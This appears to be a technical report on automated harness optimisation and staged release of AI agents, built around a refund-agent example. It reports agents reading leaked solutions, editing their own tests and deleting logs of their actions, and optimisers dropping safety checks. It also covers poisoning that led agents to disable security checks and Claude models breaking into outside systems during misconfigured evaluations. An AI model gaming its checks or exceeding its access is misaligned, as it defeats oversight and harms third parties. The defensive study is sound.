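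Some of the remaining gain came from extra computation. An optimiser may find a harness that lets the agent try for longer, which raises the score without making the agent any better at the task. On the CREATE benchmark, the researchers gave the original harness as much computation as the one from Meta-Harness. This alone recovered 49% of the gain for Claude Haiku 4.5, and with a Qwen model the original harness beat the optimised one. Shah and Kathrotia saw the same effect when they let an optimiser rewrite a whole harness without restrictions. The agent solved 17 of 40 held-out tasks instead of 2, but the optimiser had raised the agent's step limit from 12 to 28, and the agent used four times as many tokens per task.

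*Rethinking the Evaluation of Harness Evolution for Agents* (2026) proposes a stricter comparison, in which a model revises the harness for one task at a time and retries that task. If this method performs as well as an optimised harness, the optimised harness's gain probably came from the additional attempts rather than from changes that would help on other tasks.

Optimised harnesses can still carry over well to new tasks. *Hierarchical Self-Improvement* (2026) reports gains of 9 to 15.5 points on sealed test tasks in seven domains, which is 86% to 147% of the gain in training. The conflicting findings are a good reason to distrust any result that lacks separate test tasks and a baseline given equal computation.

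### AutoSaddler, repairs from diagnosed failures

*AutoSaddler* (Park, Kim and colleagues, 2026) describes an optimiser designed to produce lasting repairs. The optimiser's cycle resembles the general procedure, with three additions.

Before proposing an edit, an agent reads the traces of failed runs alongside the harness code, considers several explanations and looks for evidence for each. It must then choose from a fixed list of edits, such as adding a prompt rule, fixing a tool, writing a new tool or changing the control loop. It edits code first and text later.

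After AutoSaddler tests an edit, another agent compares the runs from before and after the edit. It sorts the tasks into those the edit fixed, broke or didn't affect, and writes down lessons. AutoSaddler stores these lessons in a family tree of all the harnesses it has tried, and can use the tree to combine edits that worked in different branches.

The researchers used substantially different tasks for training, validation and testing. In software repair, for example, each set came from different codebases. They ran GEPA and Meta-Harness on the same benchmarks, using Opus 4.6 for every method.

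| Success on test tasks | GAIA2 (simulated phone assistant) | SWE-Bench Pro (software repair) | Terminal-Bench 2.0 (command line) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starting harness | 53.0% | 37.3% | 40.0% |
| GEPA | 54.6% | 42.5% | 42.5% |
| Meta-Harness | 53.2% | 35.3% | 43.3% |
| AutoSaddler | 62.0% | 46.9% | 50.0% |

Meta-Harness barely improved on the starting harness here, and it did worse on software repair. Park and colleagues were testing their own tool and had to adapt the rival methods themselves, so the comparison may favour AutoSaddler. The Terminal-Bench test set has only 40 tasks, and AutoSaddler beat the starting harness by four of them and Terminus-KIRA by one. A second AutoSaddler search on GAIA2 reached 58.6% instead of 62.0%, so luck in the search alone can shift the result by several points.

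AutoSaddler reached its best validation score on GAIA2 after about 1,000 runs, while the other two methods used about 2,800 each without matching that score. Much of the reduction in runs came from running the validation tasks only for edits that had already helped on the batch.

Park and colleagues also removed parts of the method one at a time. Success on GAIA2 fell from 62.0% to 57.8% without in-depth diagnosis, and to 56.9% without the fixed list of edits. These drops are only slightly larger than the difference between the two full searches. Success fell much further, to 50.6%, when the researchers removed both the validation tasks and the comparison of runs before and after. The resulting harness was worse than the one the search had started from.

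For example, the optimiser added a tool for sending progress messages and code that redirected the agent to it whenever the agent tried to send an ordinary message. After this edit, the share of validation tasks that the original harness had passed but the new one failed rose from 8% to 22%. The full version of AutoSaddler proposed a similarly broad edit early on but rejected it after comparing the runs.

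Code edits broke 8% of the tasks that had worked before, compared with 17% for text edits, and fixed about the same share of the tasks they targeted (55% compared with 58%). A correction inside one tool affects only the runs that use that tool, while a sentence in a prompt can influence every later decision. But without the fixed list, the optimiser made 91.5% of its edits to text.

### Self-Harness, with the agent's own model as the optimiser

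In *Self-Harness* (Zhang, Zhang et al., 2026), the model that runs the agent also writes the edits. The optimiser groups failed runs that share a cause, so that it responds to recurring problems instead of isolated failures, and then proposes several small edits. It keeps an edit only if the agent solves more tasks on at least one of two task sets and no fewer on the other.

Across three models and three benchmarks, success rose by between 3.5 and 40.6 percentage points. Every final harness did better on both task sets, but this is partly because the rule rejects any edit that lowers either score. An edit with no effect would pass by chance more than a quarter of the time. Zhang and colleagues call one of the sets "held-out" because the model never reads its traces, but it is a validation set, since its scores are used to choose which edits to keep. They report no results on a third set of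 untouched tasks.

Repairs can also be dangerous outside the setting that produced them. The starting harness included an instruction not to repeat a failed action blindly. For one model, Qwen3.5, the optimiser tightened this to require the agent to change the command's parameters, its target or its strategy before trying again. That rule is sensible for a command that keeps failing, but a refund agent that followed it after a timeout might change the amount or the request identifier, and the payment service would then accept the second payment as a new one.

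### When a repair helps some tasks and breaks others

An optimiser for the refund agent might propose that the harness block any second call to the refund tool within a run. This would prevent 10 double refunds a day. But if 20 customers a day return two items from one order, each would miss a refund they were owed.

*EMHO* (Lee, Kim and colleagues, 2026) tackles this problem in agents that control simulated robots. Its method, EMHO-Merge, lists the tasks that an edit fixed and those that it broke, then searches the traces for a condition that distinguishes them. If it finds one, it narrows the edit instead of discarding it. For the refund agent, the condition would be whether both refunds are for the same item. The method narrows each edit only once, so the optimiser can't keep adding exceptions to a bad one.

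When one harness served several kinds of task, EMHO-Merge achieved higher average success on the search tasks than the same optimiser without the merge step. When each kind of task had its own harness, the basic optimiser raised the success rate on held-out object-handling tasks from 26.4% to 39.4% with a 27-billion-parameter model. The 39.4% is the best held-out score from any round, so it probably overstates how well a harness chosen without using those scores would do.

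Shah and Kathrotia recommend dividing the harness into modules and editing one at a time. When their optimiser raised the limit on the agent's steps from 12 to 18, success rose on the tasks it was learning from but fell on the validation tasks. They could reject that edit and keep the other three. If the optimiser had changed all four modules at once, they would have had to accept or reject the changes as a group.

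### Training a model to write the edits

The optimisers described so far use a model without training it further. *Harness-R1* (Shao, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) trained a separate model with 9 billion parameters to write edits. That model learned first from about 1,000 working examples that GPT-5.5 had written, and then from the effects of its own edits.

In each round of training, the model reads a summary of failed runs and writes eight candidate edits. An edit can add code at four points: when a run starts, before the agent decides, before an action takes effect and after the result comes back. The harness installs each edit in turn, and the agent repeats the whole batch of tasks, including those it had already solved. The reward r for an edit is the average change in score, and training then makes the edit more or less likely according to

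(r − mean of the eight rewards) / standard deviation of the eight rewards.

An edit that repairs three tasks and breaks three others therefore earns nothing.

On three benchmarks covering online shopping, household tasks and databases, the trained model's edits raised the agent's average success from 44.3% to 53.6%. Edits from several larger models without this training, including GPT-5.5, produced small or unstable gains. Training the agent itself helped more, raising its success to 59.2%, and edits then added another 5 points. Engineers who can change both the weights and the harness may therefore benefit from changing both. However, the training rewards edits for repairing the same tasks that supplied the failures, so it does not directly reward edits that work on new tasks.

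It is less clear how capable the model that writes the edits has to be. *HarnessOpt-Bench* (2026) finds that newer models are generally better optimisers. Shah and Kathrotia cite an experiment in which mid-sized models wrote edits as useful as those of the strongest ones. That experiment concerned changes to prompts and written skills, whereas *HarnessOpt-Bench* leaves the whole search to the model, including deciding what to test next. A mid-sized model may therefore be enough to write a repair once someone has diagnosed the fault.

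### Splitting, running in parallel and merging

An optimiser can also rearrange the work. Moshkovich and colleagues at IBM describe three patterns for this and the effects they expect.

| Pattern | When to use it | Quality | Delay | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Split a task into smaller ones | Results are poor | Better | Longer | Higher |
| Run tasks in parallel | Tasks depend little on each other | Unchanged | Shorter | Varies |
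| Merge tasks | Tasks overlap in purpose or data | Not stated | Shorter | Lower |

They didn't measure these effects, and splitting a task doesn't always improve quality. Suppose one agent judges refunds correctly 90% of the time, and engineers split the judgement into three parts that must all be right. The split helps only if each part succeeds more than 96.5% of the time, because 0.965³ ≈ 0.90. *Pay for the Fault, Not the Flow* (2026) describes the same trade-off, in which narrower subtasks are more reliable but each one adds another place where the work can fail. The delay depends on the longest chain of subtasks that must run one after another.

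*Right-Sizing LLM-Agent Decomposition in VAT Determination* (2026), a pilot study on sales tax, points out that splitting a task among agents can also let them work in parallel. Once one agent has determined the country and the type of product, others can look up the tax rate and any exemptions at the same time. But splitting requires more model calls and messages between agents.

The refund agent could use two of IBM's patterns at once. Currently, it requests the order record, reads it and then requests the refund policy. If a single model call requested both and the harness fetched them together, an ordinary run would take 5.9 seconds instead of 7.2, and the shop would pay for three model calls instead of four. The payment must still come after both fetches, because the agent needs both documents to decide whether the customer qualifies.

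Merging agents may improve quality. In Srinivasan and colleagues' sepsis experiment, a single agent often wrote a safer program than a team of agents did. But engineers who merge a verifier into the agent it checks lose an independent check.

### Higher scores without better work

The result of an optimisation depends on the score being optimised. Agrawal and colleagues showed this by reversing GEPA's goal so that it searched for prompts that made a model fail. It found one that still described the task correctly but included irrelevant facts about honey and dolphins, which cut GPT-5 Mini's success on mathematics problems from 76% to 10%.

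A poorly chosen score can do similar damage by accident. If the shop optimised the refund agent for customer satisfaction, double refunds wouldn't lower its score, because few customers would complain about receiving €80 instead of €40. If the shop counted every message that confirms a refund as a success, the agent could get a perfect score without refunding anyone. The score should come from the payment company's records, which the agent can't write to.

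Shah and Kathrotia collect cases from other studies in which agents or optimisers exploited the test. Coding agents looked through a project's history for a human programmer's fix. In command-line tests, agents read leaked solutions even when told not to in the prompt. Some searches produced programs that contained a table of the expected answers and failed on any other input. Agents that could edit their own tests made the tests easier to pass, and some deleted logs of their own actions.

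Prompt rules against cheating reduced casual shortcuts but did not reliably prevent them. Shah and Kathrotia therefore recommend removing the project history and network access from the test environment, scoring on hidden tests, and keeping the grading program and logs where the agent can't read or change them. In their experiment, they removed the history and graded the results outside the agent's environment. They didn't run a version without these precautions, so the experiment doesn't measure how much cheating the precautions prevented.

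### Safety behaviour that the score leaves out

An optimiser can remove a safety check if the check's overhead lowers the score more than its benefit raises it. Suppose the refund agent looks up past payments before every refund, which adds a fifth model call to each run and prevents six of the ten double refunds a day. Removing the lookup would save 20% of the model calls and lower the success rate by 0.03 percentage points. On 500 ordinary validation tasks, that is an average of 0.15 extra failures, so the results would show the saving but rarely the harm.

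Giving safety more weight in the score would help, but a large enough saving could still outweigh it. Making safety a requirement is a firmer solution. Shah and Kathrotia define the goal as finding the harness with the highest success rate among those that stay within a token limit and pass a separate acceptance test. For the refund agent, this test could plant timeouts and fail any version that pays a refund twice, however well it does otherwise.

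The main comparisons for Meta-Harness, Self-Harness and AutoSaddler measure task success and sometimes cost, but have no separate safety score, so they can't show whether the agents became less careful as they improved. Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that higher-stakes changes need stricter acceptance tests than a pass rate.

Attackers could also exploit the optimiser. Shah and Kathrotia cite an experiment in which a few poisoned training tasks led an agent to write permanent rules that switched off security checks, including the verification of encrypted web connections. The rules still applied during later, harmless tasks. The refund agent's traces contain whatever customers write, so a customer could put instructions for the optimiser into a complaint. Shah and Kathrotia recommend that no new version of a harness have wider permissions than the one before. They also advise retesting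 old versions whenever the safety rules change, because an optimiser may otherwise return to one that scored well under weaker rules.

The measured gains from these optimisers all come from benchmarks and simulations, not live systems. A benchmark gives a clear result for every run and resets the environment before the next one. With a live refund agent, a disputed refund may take weeks to settle, and a payment can't be undone to try another edit. Engineers can search for repairs in a simulation, but the optimiser can then also fit its edits to any difference between the simulated payment service and the real one.

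## Testing a change and deciding whether to apply it automatically

If a repair prevents the refund agent from issuing double refunds in simulation, its engineers still don't know how well it works with real customers or what else it changes. Engineers usually find out by releasing the repair in stages. *Software Engineering for LLM-Based Agents* (2026), a survey, describes one recommended sequence: replay of past traffic, tests in an isolated environment, a small live release, independent review and a wider release, with criteria for rolling back. *From Monolithic Blending to Agentic Orchestration* (2026) describes similar stages for a conversational assistant. Its developers first replayed requests while the old system still answered every user. They then gave the new system a little live traffic, with an immediate fallback, and expanded it by region and language.

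### Replaying recent conversations

The best-documented replay method is OpenAI's Deployment Simulation, which produced the forecasts for GPT-5.4 mentioned earlier. Williams and colleagues describe five steps:

1. The researchers take a random sample of recent conversations with the current model. They cut each one off after a user's message, which removes the old reply and everything after it.
2. The new model writes the next reply, using software that imitates the live product.
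3. An automated audit searches the new replies for kinds of misbehaviour that nobody has catalogued yet.
4. Model graders with fixed instructions count each known kind of misbehaviour. Its share of the replies is the forecast for the new model.
5. After the release, the same graders count the same behaviours in real traffic, and the researchers compare the two rates.

Williams and colleagues tracked 20 kinds of undesired behaviour, such as lying about tools, in about 1.3 million conversations with four GPT-5 models. For disallowed content, they compared the method with a set of challenging prompts, real messages that had made earlier models misbehave. The table shows how often each method correctly predicted whether a behaviour would become more or less common. Each case is one kind of content in one release.

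| | Deployment Simulation | Challenging prompts |
|---|---|---|
| Cases where the rate changed at least 1.5-fold | 12 of 13 (92%) | 7 of 13 (54%) |
| All cases | 20 of 27 (74%) | 16 of 27 (59%) |

In the first row, three of the six errors made with the challenging prompts concern extremism. Neither the old nor the new model had produced extremist content in response to these prompts, so there was no sign of which way the behaviour had changed. Without those cases, the scores are 9 of 10 and 7 of 10, a difference that chance could easily explain.

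OpenAI's *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026) also compared predicted and actual rates for 60 combinations of a behaviour and a release. The correlation was 0.91 on a logarithmic scale. The median forecast was wrong by a factor of 1.5, so a true rate of 10 in 100,000 would typically be forecast as 15 or 6.7.

A high correlation is easier to reach when some behaviours are far more common than others, and in GPT-5.4's real traffic the rates ranged from about 2 to 322 in 100,000. The simulation's forecasts were closer than simply assuming the previous model's rates for 11 of GPT-5.4's 20 behaviours, but no better on average. They were closer for 8 of the 11 behaviours whose rates changed at least 1.5-fold, but developers don't know in advance which rates will change. The previous model's rate would also have been a better forecast for calculator hacking.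 It was about 3 times too low, while the simulation's forecast was 21 times too low.

The researchers finalized their GPT-5.4 forecasts before looking at the real rates, although they had improved the simulation after the model's release. They made the forecasts for earlier models in hindsight.

OpenAI doesn't expect the method to measure behaviours that occur in fewer than 1 in 200,000 messages. At that rate, a sample of 200,000 messages contains one case on average and none 37% of the time. A sample of about 600,000 would have a 95% chance of containing at least one. Double refunds are 100 times as common, so they aren't too rare to show up in a large replay.

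### Simulated tools

Developers can replay a chat reply from the text of the conversation, but an agent's next step may depend on files and services that have changed since. Williams and colleagues therefore had a second language model supply the tools' replies. They gave it four aids:

- the original run, so that it could repeat earlier replies, including failures such as a lost connection;
- a copy of the code as it was at the time, in which it could run commands;
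- a database of past tool calls and their replies;
- read-only access to network services.

The researchers tested the simulator on about 120,000 runs by OpenAI employees using the coding agent Codex. Another model, acting as judge, tried to pick the real continuation from a pair in which the other was simulated. It picked the simulated one 11.6% of the time when the simulator had no aids and 49.5% when it had all four. A rate of 50% would mean the judge couldn't tell them apart. The researchers had tuned the simulator against this same judge, so the result may overstate how realistic the simulator is. In a more direct check, GPT-5.4 replayed its own traffic and misbehaved at rates similar to the real ones.

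For the refund agent, the simulator could copy the timeout from the original run. But if the new version then looks up the payment, the original run has no reply to copy. The simulator has to guess whether the payment appears in the record, and that guess may determine whether the agent pays again. The engineers can avoid the guess by giving the simulator the payment company's records.

### Replay with public conversations

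Because outside researchers don't have access to OpenAI's traffic, Williams and colleagues repeated the method with 100,000 conversations from WildChat, a public collection from 2023 and 2024. The average forecast was wrong by a factor of 2.44, compared with 1.75 for recent private conversations. The WildChat forecasts were right about which of two models would do better in 63.9% of comparisons, compared with 50% for guessing.

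Sheahan and Carroll (2026) found in *Can public chat data predict real-world AI misalignments?* that prediction errors for the six behaviours most relevant to agents, such as lying about tools and misrepresenting completed work, were about 37 times as large as for the others. About two-thirds of the WildChat conversations they used contain at most two user messages, and so bear little resemblance to an agent's work. Public chats can help auditors compare chat assistants, but an auditor of the refund agent would need records of real agent runs.

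### Replaying the refund agent's runs

The shop can replay more efficiently by concentrating on the situation that triggers the fault. In a week, 280 runs include a payment timeout, and the old version repeats the payment in about 70 of them. Suppose the new version replays all 280 and never repeats a payment. By the earlier rule of thumb, the engineers can be 95% confident that it repeats the payment in fewer than 3 of every 280 such runs, or fewer than three double refunds a week. This conclusion depends on how realistic the simulated payment service is.

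If the engineers replay each run from just after the timeout, the new version continues from a plan that the old version wrote, so a repair that adds a payment check to the plan would seem to do nothing. They should start these replays from the customer's message instead, and include a random sample of ordinary runs to check whether the repair disrupts normal refunds.

### What a short canary release can detect

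A canary release gives a new version a small share of real traffic while the old version handles the rest. If the refund agent's new version gets 5%, it handles 1,000 tasks a day.

Suppose an edit makes double refunds ten times as common, raising their rate to 1 in 200. A full release would cause 100 a day and cost the shop €4,000, while the canary release would cause 5 and cost €200. A rule that stops the release after three double refunds in one day has an 88% chance of stopping this version on the first day. The same rule would stop a version no worse than the old one on only 1.4% of days. *Towards trustworthy agentic AI* (2026) suggests other triggers for automatically returning to the old version, such as leaks of private data and unusual patterns of tool calls.

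How long a canary release should run depends on what it is testing for. *When Generic Prompt Improvements Hurt* (2026) recommends 5–10% of traffic for 24 to 48 hours. That is long enough to catch a large deterioration but too short to confirm the refund agent's repair. Even if the repair did nothing, the canary release would have a 61% chance of showing no double refunds after one day at 5% of traffic, and a 14% chance after two days at 10%.

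### How many runs it takes to confirm a repair

By the rule of thumb used earlier, the engineers need about 6,000 runs without a double refund to be 95% confident that the rate is now below 1 in 2,000. At 5% of traffic, that takes six days. A good repair can still fail this test. If the new version's true rate is 1 in 20,000, it has a 26% chance of producing at least one double refund in 6,000 runs. The engineers could allow one double refund, but would then need about 9,500 runs for the same confidence. They must choose a rule before the release starts. If they start with the stricter rule and extend the test whenever a double refund appears, a bad version gets two chances to pass.

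Measuring an improvement takes far more runs. Suppose the engineers want to detect a fall from 1 in 2,000 to 1 in 4,000. They accept a 5% chance of seeing a difference where there is none, and want 80% power, which means an 80% chance of detecting the fall if it is real. With equal numbers of runs for the old rate p₁ and the new rate p₂, each version needs

n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / (p₁ − p₂)² ≈ 94,000.

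The old version would produce about 47 double refunds in that many runs, and the new one about 23 or 24. The test takes a little over nine days if each version gets half the traffic, and well over a month if the new version stays at 5%.

Engineers can test a change in fewer runs by planting faults in a simulation. Halving the overall rate means cutting the share of timeouts after which the agent pays again from 25% to 12.5%. By the same formula, detecting that drop takes about 150 timeouts per version. In live traffic, 150 timeouts occur in about 75,000 runs, but in a simulation engineers can plant one in every run. They can therefore measure the agent's response to a timeout in simulation and use the canary release to look for problems that the simulation lacks.

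### When the detector misses cases

These calculations assume that the engineers notice every double refund. If their detector catches only a share s of the cases, the number of runs without an alarm that they need for a rate p becomes

n ≈ 3 / (p × s).

| Share of cases the detector catches | Runs without an alarm | Days at 5% of traffic |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | 6,000 | 6 |
| 90% | 6,700 | 7 |
| 50% | 12,000 | 12 |
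| 20% | 30,000 | 30 |

With a detector that catches 20% of cases, six days without a detection would show only that the rate is below 1 in 400. The engineers may also be unsure of s, the share the detector catches. In the earlier example of misleading customer messages, the grader appeared to catch 20%, but the true share could have been as low as 11%. Allowing for the lower figure would raise the requirement to about 55,000 runs.

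False alarms cause the opposite problem. A grader that wrongly flags 1% of runs would raise 60 alarms in 6,000 runs, so even a perfect version would fail unless someone checked each alarm. For double refunds, the shop can avoid both problems by counting payments in the payment company's records.

### Comparing versions in live traffic

Both versions should run at the same time. If the shop compared this week's new version with last week's old one, a faster payment service could make a useless repair look successful. *Retrain, Alert, or Rollback?* (2026) points out that the traffic used for the comparison keeps changing even during a canary release, so it treats the length of the comparison and the threshold for rolling back as settings to test by experiment.

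A computer should randomly assign each customer to one version for the whole test. If a customer switched versions partway through a complaint, nobody could tell which version caused a second refund. The versions also need separate long-term memories, because notes written by one could change how the other behaves.

*Building Customer Support AI Agents at 100M-User Scale* (Gupta, Pacheco and colleagues, 2026) reports live experiments at the digital bank Nubank on an agent that answers customers waiting for a bank card. The team first used model graders on test conversations to discard unpromising versions. They then tried ten new versions with real customers, starting each at 1% of traffic, and measured customer satisfaction and the share of customers who needed no human help.

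Satisfaction rose by 37 percentage points from the starting version, and the share of customers helped without a human rose by 29 points. Much of the gain came from new tools and procedures, since the starting version could only search a knowledge base or transfer the customer. Versions with fewer failures in the offline tests generally had more satisfied customers, and a version that barely improved offline brought almost no gain. This supports using offline tests to choose candidates, but the comparison excludes versions that the team had discarded because of those tests.

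Nubank's experience also shows why engineers need to test a change of model like any other change. Without an explicit instruction, GPT-4.1 had looked up a customer's data before answering, but GPT-5 sometimes did not. The team fixed this by adding one instruction, and GPT-5 then produced better live results. Gupta and colleagues warn that satisfaction can rise if an agent transfers difficult customers to people, so they track transfers as well as satisfaction, though neither measure would reveal a double refund.

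### When engineers test many versions

Engineers who check a live comparison every day and stop as soon as it looks significant will often be wrong. Ten evenly spaced checks raise the chance of a false positive from 5% to about 19%. An optimiser that keeps proposing versions causes a similar problem, because a useless version will eventually pass by luck.

*Evidence-Governed Adoption of Self-Generated Updates in Autonomous AI Agents* (Lonkar, 2026) proposes a limit on the total chance of error across all versions. Engineers freeze each version before its final test and use fresh data that the optimiser has not seen. If the limit is 5%, the first version is allowed a chance of error of about 3%, the second 0.8% and the tenth 0.03%. These amounts shrink quickly enough that the total never exceeds 5%, however many versions the optimiser proposes. Later versions therefore need more data to pass.

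Lonkar also compares each version's protected abilities with those of a fixed reference version. If engineers compared each version only with its predecessor and allowed a loss of one percentage point each time, a score could fall ten points over ten releases without any test failing.

A statistical test can accept harmful changes if the grader overrates new versions. In Lonkar's computer simulation, harmful versions lowered the true score by 0.10, but the grader overrated them by 0.25. A procedure that treated the grader's scores as accurate accepted at least one harmful version in 2,997 of 3,000 series of ten versions. A procedure that measured the grader's error separately accepted no harmful versions, but it also rejected about a third of the good ones when it had 5,000 observations for each test and another 5,000 to measure the grader's error. Lonkar did not test the procedure on a real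 agent.

### Rescuing a run that is under way

The stages described so far take days, but some failures need a response in seconds. An automatic intervention can either rescue one run or change the system for all later runs. A mistaken rescue usually affects one customer, while a mistaken change affects everyone until someone reverses it.

*AI Runtime Infrastructure* (Cruz, 2026) argues for software that intervenes during a run, because a log can't restore a run that is already beyond recovery. The experiment by Wang and colleagues described at the start supports this, since interrupting runs midway worked much better than repairing them afterwards.

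Babu and Agrawal (2026), in *Self-Healing Agentic Orchestrators for Reliable Tool-Augmented Large Language Model Systems*, tested software that classifies a failure and picks from a fixed list of responses, such as correcting a tool's arguments, fetching newer information or asking a person. It limits attempts, time and cost, and checks the result afterwards. On 100 tasks with planted faults, it succeeded 98.8% of the time, compared with 94.5% for trying again and 93.8% for making a new plan. With only one recovery attempt allowed, the figures were 94.0%, 85.3% and 88.2% respectively.

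In one example, Babu and Agrawal suggest that a timeout may justify waiting and trying again. This works for a tool that only reads data, but it is dangerous for the payment tool, where it causes the double refund. A list for the refund agent would have to treat that tool differently, for instance by holding any second payment for the same item until someone has checked the first.

### Letting a system change itself

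Moshkovich and colleagues at IBM use the term "interventional analytics" for tools that alter a running system to study or improve it. Besides the temporary detailed logging described earlier, they list four interventions:

- sending the results of an analysis back to the agents so that they can use them in decisions;
- adjusting settings;
- inserting artificial tasks to see how the system responds;
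- replacing a model, tool or agent with another.

They require explicit approval from a developer for such changes. The last stage of Moshkovich and Zeltyn's later pipeline applies improvements without approval when confidence is high. Their examples include editing prompts, changing timeouts, switching models and updating guardrails, all without a new release. They don't define high confidence. A change that bypasses the release process would also bypass the replay and canary stages unless engineers built those into the automatic system. *VIGIL* (2025) describes a separate program that monitors an agent's logs and proposes changes to the agent's prompt and code. Ordinary code controls most of the process, and a language model does the higher-level reasoning and writes the edits.

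An automatic repair can start only if something detects the failure. *Blind to What They Can Fix* (2026) studied programs that agents had written and equipped with their own checks. After the researchers changed the programs' environment, some programs failed without raising an alarm. When the researchers called the agent Codex anyway, without telling it what had changed, it repaired 69 of 77 such failures in a video game and all 92 in two other settings. The weak point for Codex was therefore detection, but two smaller open models did much worse in one of these settings because their repairs failed.

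### How often self-made changes do harm

*Self-Healing Harness for Runtime Oversight of Agent Self-Modification* (Tayebati, Kumar and colleagues, 2026) tests agents that write their own rules. After a failure, the agent proposed a rule, and separate software decided whether to keep it. Where possible, the software replayed up to three failed runs and up to two runs that had gone well in some respect. It kept the rule only if a score on the original problem rose by at least 0.05 and no other measured score fell by that much.

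The software used replay to decide on 803 proposed rules, keeping 420 and rejecting 383. Of the rejected rules, 211 had fixed the original problem but made something else worse. If the software had checked only the original problem, it would have kept 631 rules, a third of which had caused harm in replay. The true share of harmful rules may be higher, because two runs can't reveal every side effect. On command-line tasks, where replay was impossible, the software used a weaker test and rejected no proposals.

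Rules that help individually can also do harm in combination. In one series of tasks, GPT-5.6 Luna's rules grew from 13 to 70, and it went from leading the unmodified agent by 1.7 points to trailing it by 1.6. Every rule had passed its own test. The system also replayed stored failures with all the rules in force, but this check did not detect the gradual decline across other tasks. Engineers should therefore limit the number of active rules and regularly compare the agent using the full set with one that has no rules.

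The overall benefit was modest. Agents with the system scored higher in all 16 comparisons, but only two differences were statistically clear. Total cost rose by 72%, and runs took 1.7 to 7 times as long. Tayebati and colleagues didn't test a version that kept every proposed rule, so the experiment doesn't show how much of the gain came from rejecting bad ones.

### Limits on automatic changes

Tayebati and colleagues kept the grader, the acceptance test and the stored runs out of the agent's reach, much as Shah and Kathrotia recommend for optimisers. Lonkar says a version must not change during its canary release, because the results would then come from a mix of versions.

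Lonkar also recommends sorting changes by risk before testing them. New wording for a harmless message needs less scrutiny than a change to payments or access to private data. For the refund agent, the division could look like this:

| Action | Who decides | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Switch on detailed logging for a day | Software | The agent's behaviour stays the same, though the shop stores more personal data |
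| Hold a second payment for the same item | Software at first, then a person | A false alarm only delays one refund |
| Return to the previous version | Software | Engineers already know how this version behaves |
| Reword the description of the order tool | Software, after replay and a canary release | The change is easy to reverse but can affect every run |
| Change the payment tool or its retry rules | A person, after the same tests | A mistake can move money |
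| Change permissions, graders or release tests | A person, outside the automatic system | Software that can edit its own tests can approve anything |

### What rollback can and can't undo

Rollback means restoring an earlier version. It is quickest when engineers have kept the components separate, as in the conversational assistant described above, where operators could restore one component without changing the others. For the refund agent, a complete rollback covers the prompt, model, tool definitions and harness code. If the faulty version also wrote misleading notes to long-term memory, the engineers have to delete those notes or restore an earlier copy of the memory. They should rehearse the full rollback before a release, because an untested one can fail when they need it.

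Rolling back the agent doesn't recover money it has already paid out. Lonkar recommends identifying irreversible actions in advance and giving them stricter controls. During a canary release, the shop could delay the new version's refunds by an hour so that software can cancel duplicates before the money leaves. The shop also needs a procedure for recovering money from customers, and someone with the authority to stop the release at any time.

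### The case for speed and the case for approval

Waiting for a person to roll back a bad update can be expensive. Suppose an update goes live in the evening and makes the refund agent pay twice in 1 of every 20 tasks. If nobody reacts for eight hours, the agent makes about 330 double refunds, worth more than €13,000. Software that restores the old version within five minutes limits this to three or four double refunds. Automatic rollback is also fairly safe, because the worst likely result of a false alarm is that customers get the old version.

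The same argument is much weaker for new repairs. The original fault costs €400 a day, so a day of human review adds at most €400, while a hasty repair could cost far more. If software had edited the agent after every alarm from the single grader in the earlier screening example, about 200 of its 209 daily edits would have been responses to false alarms. It is usually best to let software stop harm immediately and give people time to judge the permanent repair.

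Human approval also has limits. In Tayebati and colleagues' experiment, agents proposed 2,306 rules. At ten minutes each, reviewing them would take one person almost ten working weeks, and a reviewer under that pressure might approve most without much thought. Automatic tests should therefore reject weak proposals first. For each remaining proposal, the reviewer needs to see the exact edit, the failed runs that prompted it, which tasks it fixed or broke in replay, and how to undo it.

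### IBM's survey of practitioners

In the survey by Moshkovich and colleagues, about six of the 38 respondents (16%) would trust a system to intervene automatically. Even if the respondents had been a random sample, the 95% confidence interval would run from about 7% to 30%.

The respondents were not a random sample. The researchers contacted various teams and tried to include different roles, but most respondents worked in research departments. When asked their main reason for using analytics tools, 73% chose development, and only a few chose testing or running live systems. People who have to respond to failures at night might value automatic intervention more, or they might trust it less because they have seen it go wrong.

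The survey also dates from January 2025, and models have improved greatly since then. It measured trust rather than how well automatic interventions work. Its single figure covers actions ranging from switching on extra logging to replacing a model, and the same person could reasonably accept the first and refuse the second.

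## How Anthropic investigated four incidents in 2026

In July 2026, Anthropic discovered that its Claude models had entered the computer systems of outside organisations without permission. The models did this during security evaluations that were wrongly connected to the internet, not while working for customers. Over the next three months, Anthropic searched its records for similar cases, tested several explanations and changed how it trains and tests its models.

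### Seven runs with an open connection

Each evaluation was a capture-the-flag exercise, in which a model has to break into a simulated network and find a hidden piece of information. The aim was to learn what a model could do for an attacker, so Anthropic ran the exercises without the safeguards that block such work in its released products. An outside company, Irregular, had built the exercises. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) explains that the prompt told Claude it had no internet access, but that it did have access because of a misunderstanding between the two companies. The prompt set no limits on where Claude could look.

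Seven runs went wrong, each with roughly 10 to 34 hours of active work.

| Model | What happened | How it ended |
|---|---|---|
| Early version of Claude Opus 4.6 | Its target became unreachable and it couldn't end the task. It entered an outside organisation's system and read one person's data | It used up its token budget |
| Claude Opus 4.7 (four runs) | It mistook a real company for the fictional one with almost the same name, and copied and changed user data | The company's system stopped responding |
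| Internal research model | After its target shut down, it entered an unrelated organisation's system | It recognised a real company and stopped |
| Claude Mythos 5 | It published harmful software in a public repository, and 15 outside systems installed it. It then reached a security company's database | The session timed out |

In every run, the model was still trying to solve the exercise. Anthropic found no sign that any model pursued another goal, worked with other agents or hid what it had done.

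### The search and the missed batch

On 21 July, OpenAI disclosed that its models had escaped from a test environment. On 23 July, Anthropic began searching its records and stopped all its cyber evaluations. It found three incidents the next day. Until then, neither Anthropic nor Irregular had known about the open connection. The two affected organisations that Anthropic reached that month hadn't noticed anything either.

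The search covered 141,006 runs in which Anthropic thought Claude could have reached the internet. Six of them, or about 1 in 23,500, belonged to the three incidents. Such runs were about a twelfth as common as the refund agent's double refunds. A random sample of 1,000 runs would have had a 96% chance of containing none of the six.

Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) reports that the company's search had missed a batch of transcripts. To get results quickly, the company had used an agentic search, in which a model chooses where to look. Staff noticed the gap in August while gathering material for an outside reviewer. The batch contained a fourth incident, which involved the early version of Opus 4.6. It dated from January, before the other three.

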